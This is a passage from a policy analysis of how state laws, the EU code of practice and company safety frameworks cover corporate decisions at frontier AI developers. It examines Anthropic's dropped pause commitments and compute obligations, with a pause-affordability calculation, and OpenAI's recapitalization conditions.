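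The law's brief governance provision requires the company to describe the internal practices that ensure it carries out its framework. It does not require a responsible officer, a minimum budget or a safety team of any particular size.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue for any company subject to these duties. Public proof that the company had broken its own rules would probably harm it more than the penalty. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

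### Protection for whistleblowers

The law protects whistleblowers whatever a company writes in its framework. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who could fix it, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. The report must concern a violation of the law, or a catastrophic risk from the company's activities that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". Breaking the framework is itself a violation, so these employees can report that too.

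California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must offer the covered employees an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report, which substantially limits dismissals.

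Anthropic's own channels let staff report some failures that might not break any law. The company's Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, describes an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. It also describes an emergency system and a general forum for safety concerns.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

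Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks that the two states require as "identical" and notes that both states define catastrophic risk the same way. California's clauses on internal use, security and governance should therefore have counterparts in New York. Both states also require reports of serious incidents to indicate whether the incident was associated with internal use.

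New York's act differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, while the state's attorney general will enforce others. The office can also write regulations, which could, for instance, define extensive internal use. California's law leaves that definition to the companies. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and may seek a similar leading role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm also warned that both state laws could conflict with a federal executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

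### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice covers more of how a company is run. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to write a framework, assess risks throughout a model's life, and set a security goal that accounts for insiders as well as outside attackers. Their management must also make sure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

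The code describes these resources in more detail than the California law or the company documents do. They matter because safety teams compete with product teams for engineers and chips. A company that cut its safety staff or gave their computing time to a product launch could fall short of the code without changing any model. However, the code requires resources appropriate to the risk rather than a fixed share of the budget, so a regulator would need inside information to show a breach. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework identifies the subsidiaries and boards responsible for compliance but gives no figures for safety staff or computing power.

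Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against those who raise concerns. The example about incentives comes close to a rule on pay, since a bonus that depends on a launch date gives an employee a reason to play down a bad test result. But because it is only an example, it does not oblige a company to change its bonuses.

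The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that never leaves the company. For models already subject to the act, OpenAI lists riskier integration into its own systems as one reason to update its risk assessment. The European Commission's powers to enforce the act for these models date from August 2026, according to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026).

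### Why companies wrote separate compliance documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and OpenAI published its own compliance document in May 2026. Both companies kept their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

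Part of the reason is that the laws and the companies define the danger differently. OpenAI's legal document takes its cutoff of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A single document would have to define catastrophe in two ways or apply its strictest rules to much smaller harms.

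The lists of risks have diverged as well. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, none of which has its own threshold in the voluntary policy. That policy has a threshold for automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and AI itself.

Keeping the two documents separate also affects which promises a state can enforce. Anthropic's duty to review major contracts and its limits on non-disparagement clauses are in the voluntary policy. If the company signed a major partnership without the required review, California's penalty for breaking a framework would probably not apply, because Anthropic has designated the other document as its legal framework. An attorney general might argue otherwise, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess,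 and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the policy.

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law does this only for commitments in the document it requires, where a company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement doesn't cover Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company rewrote less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic explained those changes publicly, but under its own rules rather than the law's.

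A combined document would have its own drawbacks. If breaking any promise could bring a penalty, company lawyers would have good reason to remove the vague but ambitious ones, and a duty to review contracts might be among the first they cut. A separate voluntary framework lets a company experiment with wider scope at little legal risk, but the clauses that do most to cover corporate decisions are then also the hardest to enforce. The two kinds of document are not fully separate, since OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment.

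### Bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

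The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would most expand what the government can see. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to observe internal use directly instead of relying on quarterly summaries. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A company under such a limit might not need all the computing power it had contracted to buy, so the rule could affect financing without mentioning it. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

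In a June proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that a federal law should displace state rules only for the functions Congress chooses to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also argued that complying with the federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

### Decisions the laws leave out

Of the five kinds of corporate decision, financing is the one these rules cover least. The EU code addresses money for managing risk but, like the companies' own clauses on resources, does not limit what a company may borrow or promise to spend on computing power. Apart from its revenue threshold, SB 53 mentions company finances mainly to exclude a fall in equity value from what counts as property damage. The attorneys general who set conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization relied on other laws.

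For infrastructure and procurement, the laws regulate security but do not require a review of the lease or purchase itself. The security clauses, like OpenAI's vetting of suppliers, do not limit how dependent a company becomes on any one supplier.

Partnerships receive little more attention. SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a company can offer an existing model to a new partner without publishing another report. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency, so these contracts can limit the safety law, the reverse of making contracts subject to safety review.

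The laws cover staff most fully, through the whistleblower protections and the code's requirement for adequate resources. The whistleblower rules could also expose other decisions, because they protect reports about a developer's "activities" and not only about its models. In principle, that includes a loan or a hosting contract that creates a catastrophic risk. But the strongest protection goes to employees who work on safety incidents, and most of the people who negotiate loans and leases work in other departments.

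## Anthropic's finances and the ability to pause training

The laws cover financing less than any other kind of corporate decision, but Anthropic's first framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), had a rule about it. Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. The promise also covered a long delay between training a model and deploying it. During a pause or delay, the company would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had.

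Such a clause was useful because the rest of the policy could force Anthropic to pause training. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a test showed warning signs and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, it had to stop training. Nobody could predict when a pause would happen or how long it would last, because Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for its higher levels. A company that had budgeted for every model to arrive on time might not be able to afford such a pause.

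The clause set no minimum cash reserve and did not specify how long a pause Anthropic should be able to afford. But the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. In principle, then, someone had to consider each time whether the company's finances would allow a pause.

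### How the finance clause disappeared

Anthropic dropped the clause in version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. That version's changelog, which is more than a page long, explains many smaller changes, such as the longer interval between tests, but does not mention finances. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version in general terms as more flexible and nuanced.

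The closest thing to a replacement covers pauses in training a model that needs better security than the company has. Anthropic promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses." This might make a pause easier for staff to accept, but it doesn't cover the cloud providers and lenders that the company would still have to pay. Version 2.0 also required exercises to prepare for a pause and made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources to the policy. Neither duty limits what the company may promise to spend on computing power.

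Anthropic may have considered the clause redundant, since a promise to pause already implies the ability to do so. It may also have thought a long pause unlikely. In version 2.0, it expected temporary safeguards to be enough in most cases and stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, to be rarely needed. Both explanations are guesses, because the company gave no reason.

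The same 2024 rewrite introduced the officer's duty to review "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)", which excluded contracts for computing power. By version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic had changed "i.e." to "e.g.", making deployment partnerships only one example. Anthropic did not explain this edit in the changelog either. The edit may have been a deliberate expansion or just a correction, but it is the main reason anyone can now argue that the officer should review a compute commitment.

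### The end of the pause commitment

For sixteen months, Anthropic still promised to pause training under certain conditions but no longer promised to make sure it could afford a pause. Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company had to stop training any model at least as capable until that security was in place. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, writing that it could not commit to following its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

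Besides citing practical difficulties with thresholds and regulation, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on without any, it said, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

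Some critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. A writer quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for an industry-wide pause, but thought an ill-considered promise would be an odd reason to do so. The writer therefore thought Anthropic was right to abandon the promise, but should still be held accountable for breaking it. The first reaction at GovAI was also rather negative, although its analysis noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

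Anthropic's defenders can reply that the commitment was always conditional. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling recklessly. Version 2.0 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections.

But those exceptions came with duties. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Version 2.0 would have required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and used the existing exception if that situation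 arose. Removing the pledge in advance also removed Anthropic's main reason to plan its finances around a pause.

Two narrower duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. First, Anthropic must delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, it must delay until it has matched their safeguards. In version 3.0, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

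Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The conditions also affect how much a pause would cost. A delay that ends when a rival catches up would probably last months, since the leading companies have rarely been far apart. Matching rivals' safeguards could take longer, and those rivals would be selling newer models in the meantime.

### What Anthropic owes for computing power

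Anthropic's finances became public eight months later, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. A US company must submit this document before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had amended the filing three times by November 17.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion, even while it was training new models.

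The commitments are much larger. Anthropic left the total blank in its original filing, and commentators' estimates ranged from about $750 billion to $800 billion. The first amendment to the filing put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). By November 10 the total had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

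EconoTimes gives $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion for the period before the end of 2030. It is unclear whether the larger figure includes the smaller one, so the table shows both possibilities. The annual averages assume even payments within each period.

| Period | Due if the $451.6 billion includes the first year | Average per year | Due if it does not | Average per year |
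|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $451.6 billion | $139 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $378.6 billion | $25 billion |

On either reading, the heaviest payments come between late 2027 and 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Even if Anthropic had no other costs, revenue at that rate would not cover the average annual payments in those years.

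How much money Anthropic would save by pausing training depends on the terms of its cloud contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's share is the largest, at $121.3 billion. But Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so a delay in building a data center would also delay the payments.

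Other contracts are easier to leave. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-center clusters under an agreement that runs until May 2029, but that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also leases Google's chips from a separate entity that bought them and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If a long pause left Anthropic unable to make its lease payments, Broadcom and the lenders could bear some of the loss, so they would have good reason to oppose one.

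Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of what its commitments require it to pay in the twelve months after September 30. It has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make its income more secure during a pause.

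Flexible computing contracts are also expensive. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reported that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. A company that wanted to be able to pause training would choose short-term contracts, since it could let them expire. But a rival with ten-year contracts would pay less for the same chips and could undercut it on price.

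According to EconoTimes, chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so it should still be able to pay for them if growth is weak. This is some preparation for a pause, since a company that can survive poor sales can probably also survive a delayed model. But a company that has stopped training can't release a better model to win customers back, as a company with weak sales could. Kahn quotes a more direct statement from the prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for the commitments.

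### What investors learned about slowing down

Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz found little in the S-1 filing to suggest that the company would slow down alone to reduce those risks. By his reading, Anthropic accepts embedded outside evaluators but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. He describes its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He accuses the company of playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

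Investors can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement, so the prospectus is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a blog post would be. It is also consistent with the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which made delays depend on competitors. However, a prospectus is not a safety policy, and a company selling shares has good reason to sound like a normal business.

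According to Rijo, the first amendment added a warning to investors that Anthropic "may imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If it does, and is also clearly ahead of its rivals, it could have to delay development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also told investors in the same document that it must grow rapidly to pay its bills, and the policy does not require anyone to reconcile that need with a possible delay.

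### Who could order a pause after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, but its ownership structure gives public shareholders little power to prevent a pause. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove the other directors, who make up a majority of the board. Neither the founders' special share nor the Trust's carries any right to profits. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold non-voting shares.

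Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors who voted for a pause could cite that duty if shareholders sued them over lost profits.

However, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. For now, a long pause would probably need the founders' support. Many employees own shares, which would give them their own reasons to hesitate.

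Anthropic's contracts remain binding regardless of who controls the votes. The founders could halt training without asking any outside shareholder, but they couldn't vote to cancel the payments to Google. Anthropic therefore has to protect its ability to pause before it signs a contract, when the current policy provides at most a review by the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### An illustration: how long could training stop?

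A rough calculation shows how much these contracts restrict the company. The following is an illustration and not a forecast. It asks how long Anthropic could go without training new models if its existing ones kept earning, which is the arrangement the 2023 clause envisaged. It assumes that:

- The pause starts on October 1, 2026, and Anthropic has $131 billion in cash.
- Existing models keep earning at the third-quarter rate, or $67.8 billion a year.
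- Anthropic pays all its commitments on schedule, can't resell unused capacity and buys no more. The capacity it has is enough to serve its customers.
- The $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, and payments are even within each period.
- All other costs, such as salaries, come to $16 billion a year.
- The company raises no money and pays no interest or taxes.

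The figure for other costs subtracts computing and infrastructure expenses from the company's operating costs, which were $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for six months. Kahn gives higher computing costs, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, which would lower the other costs to about $10 billion a year and lengthen the pause by roughly three months.

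In the first year, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion and pay out $86.7 billion, leaving it with $112 billion in cash. From October 2027, its costs would rise to $133 billion a year, so it would lose about $65 billion a year and run out of money after another 1.7 years, around the middle of 2029. It would still have roughly $630 billion of commitments ahead of it.

Revenue would probably not hold steady that long, because customers could move to rivals with newer models. But Anthropic has raised more money since then. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the base offering at about $81 billion. The table adds all of that to the company's cash, ignoring fees and the small portion of shares that existing holders planned to sell.

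| Revenue during the pause | With $131 billion in cash | With another $81 billion from the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Falls by a quarter at once | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Falls by half at once | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |

If the $451.6 billion does not include the first year's payments, the pauses become two to nine months shorter. Canceling the SpaceX contract would add about half a year to the pause in the steady-revenue case, provided the schedule counts the contract's payments in full. Reselling spare capacity would also help, and Anthropic might find buyers easily while computing power is scarce.

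These results suggest that Anthropic can afford the kind of pause its policy still requires. A delay of six months, or even a year, would be expensive but would not threaten the company's survival. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because to break even after 2027 without a new model, Anthropic would need almost twice its current revenue from aging models.

The calculation also measures only when the money would run out. Managers would feel pressure to resume training long before that, as losses grew and the share price fell. A rule based on such a calculation could still be useful, because a board would see how much a new contract shortens the longest pause the company can afford. The 2023 clause did not require this calculation. Since it never specified the length of a pause, Anthropic could have signed all of these contracts and argued that two years of cash was enough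 to comply.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that companies have made were much shorter. OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning in August 2026 lasted two weeks. The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development applies to models at the Critical level, which OpenAI did not formally assign to Astra until September, so the pause came before the rule clearly applied. The threshold influenced the decision, but OpenAI chose how long to pause and let some training of Astra continue.

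Anthropic also paused training to a limited extent that summer. By then, its policy required a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Unless one of those situations applied, the pause was voluntary, which version 3.1 of the policy allowed.

Short pauses like these put little strain on a company's finances. At the rate Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, two idle weeks would waste about $750 million, less than 1 percent of its cash. A company can keep selling its existing products during a pause, and its researchers can do other work. The summer pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks when its leaders are worried enough, but they do not show that it could stop for a year.

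Anthropic's later pause on general releases of new advanced models is closer to the second case in the 2023 clause, a long delay between training and deployment. Such a delay can strain a company's finances more than a short halt in training, because the company has already paid for the new model but can't yet sell it widely. It may also keep paying to train the next one.

### Money from the Gulf states

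Few investors can supply the tens of billions of dollars that a company with commitments on this scale needs. In 2024, according to CNBC, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for a block of its shares, citing national security. By July 2025 it had changed course on money from other Gulf states. Kylie Robison of WIRED reported that month in *Leaked Memo* (2025) that Amodei had told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

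Amodei mainly argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. But he still opposed building large data centers in the Gulf because it would give authoritarian governments a hold on the AI supply chain.

Amodei also acknowledged that the investments would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside, and that critics would accuse the company of hypocrisy. He worried that investors could gain soft power without formal rights. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse a government's request for something else, such as a data center, if that government might contribute to the next funding round. He proposed finding out how much money Anthropic could get without such concessions and then holding firm. He wrote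 that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Part of Amodei's reasoning resembled the case for ending the pause commitment seven months later. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted to prevent a race to the bottom in which AI companies became increasingly entangled with the Gulf states, but that once its rivals had taken the money, abstaining alone would only put the company at a disadvantage. In both cases, Anthropic gave up a restriction on itself because its competitors had not accepted the same one. The argument has some force each time, but a company could use it to abandon almost any burdensome safety measure, since some rival will nearly always do less.

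Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026. Such investors have little formal influence because the founders and the Trust control the votes. The listing may also have reduced their informal influence, since Anthropic can now raise money from the public. But a large investor has more influence when the company badly needs its next funding round, and compute commitments increase that need. A company that can pay its bills for two years without new money can more easily refuse an investor's request.

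The Responsible Scaling Policy gave nobody a formal role in the 2025 decision. Version 2.2, then in force, covered capability thresholds, safeguards and the governance of both. Version 2.0 had limited the Responsible Scaling Officer's review of contracts to deployment partnerships, and the next two updates listed no change to that limit. Under the current wording, an investment agreement could count as a major contract. The officer would then have to check that it was consistent with the policy, but the policy has no rule about whose money Anthropic may accept or what investors may ask for in return.

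## OpenAI's recapitalization and the attorneys general

Because it needed capital, OpenAI completed a recapitalization on October 28, 2025, changing who owns the company and on what terms. The Preparedness Framework played no part in this decision because it applies to deployments and to models under development. But the framework relies on OpenAI's board as its final check, so a change in who controls the board can weaken the framework even if its text stays the same.

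### What changed in ownership and control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, capped investors' profits, and was to receive anything above the cap. It also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

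Investors had obvious reasons to want a more conventional structure, since the caps limited their returns and the nonprofit's directors owed their loyalty to a charitable mission. In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that this episode started the effort to restructure. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reported that the new structure also freed the company to sell shares to the public and make deals with new partners.

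Under OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. Directors with a duty to shareholders would then have taken over the final check in the Preparedness Framework. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

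The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new terms. The Foundation gave up its right to profits above the caps and received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

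### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them power over a transaction that no AI safety law covered. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the beneficiary in OpenAI's mission is "all of humanity." California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the recapitalization in return for commitments. The main documents are the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which summarizes Delaware's conditions.

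On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This is much stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose boards decide for themselves how to weigh competing interests (Claims Journal, 2026). However, a director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, which would make revenue relevant to the decision. The rule binds directors, but managers make most of the daily decisions about safety.

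The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation's board. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security in developing and deploying models. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It could therefore stop a model that had passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, or one that posed a risk the framework does not track, such as mass persuasion.

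The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have at least one other director who was not on the company's board.

The committee already had the power to stop releases. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns. The attorneys general made it much harder for OpenAI to take that power away.

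California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI must also warn California before any material change to the committee's authority, though the agreement sets no minimum notice period. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. These notices give the states time to go to court, but not a veto. California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice.

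### How the conditions compare with the Preparedness Framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, company leadership makes decisions with advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group, and those decisions stand unless the board reverses them. Under an approval right, by contrast, the company needs the committee's agreement before it can go ahead. A contract that OpenAI has not published determines how often the company must seek that agreement.

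The framework is stricter about training, since it requires a halt at the Critical level. The California agreement gives the committee oversight of development, but the only halt it mentions is to a release. The committee could argue that the "mitigation measures" it may require include a pause in training. The company could answer that the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest measure the committee can require.

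| Question | Preparedness Framework | Attorneys general's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Company leadership; the board can overrule it | The committee, whatever the test results |
| Who can stop training? | Leadership, which must do so at the Critical level | Unclear |
| Which risks count? | Severe harm, mainly in three tracked categories | Any safety or security issue |
| Does it cover a sale of the company? | No | Yes, the Foundation must approve |
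| Does it cover loans and compute commitments? | No | Only if they count as safety or security issues |
| Who can enforce it? | Company leadership and the board | The attorneys general |
| Who can change it? | Leadership, after advice from the advisory group | In California, OpenAI can end the agreement only with the state's written consent |

The conditions could cover some corporate decisions that the framework misses. If OpenAI wanted to move model weights to a cheaper and less secure data center, the committee could claim a right to approve the move. If the question came before the company's board, the directors could not count the savings in favor of the move. But someone would first have to recognize the data center lease as a security issue and bring it to the committee or the board.

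A large compute commitment is a harder case. It is arguably a safety issue because it could make a pause unaffordable, but most companies would treat it as ordinary business. The agreement lists several transactions that need the Foundation's approval, including a sale of the company's material assets and the creation of some kinds of voting shares, but borrowing and buying computing power are not among them.

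Disputes under the California agreement go to a state court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so a judge would choose the remedy. Employees and members of the public are not parties to it and probably could not sue to enforce it, though they could complain to the state. The attorneys general can also act against Foundation directors who neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain interprets this to include committee members who allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

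OpenAI could end the Foundation's control without breaking the agreement. That control lasts only as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up. California would probably be entitled to notice, but it would need legal grounds to stop the board.

OpenAI has not updated its framework to match the conditions. The current version still describes a single board and does not mention that the committee can halt a release. OpenAI promised in that version to review the framework at least once a year.

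### Objections to the restructuring

Many critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that the deal's details could revive worries about OpenAI misusing its charitable tax exemptions (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). In a longer version published by San Jose Inside, *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, they described the nonprofit's control as nominal and saw numerous ways for the company to end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal of Altman is a possible counterexample, but his quick return supports Weissman's point that formal control may not be enough.

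Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose authors work for two AI policy and legal groups, considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the 2024 plan. Its main concern was that the same people, with one exception at the time, sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. A director who wants the company to succeed commercially is unlikely to oversee it strictly as a member of the nonprofit's board. The campaign also objected that the company's board decides whether its own members are independent, and that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

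Shareholders' power to remove directors might matter less than it seems. If votes follow share ownership, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote together to reach the two-thirds needed for removal. The Foundation would then appoint the replacement. Still, a director who expected to lose such a vote might be more reluctant to support an expensive delay.

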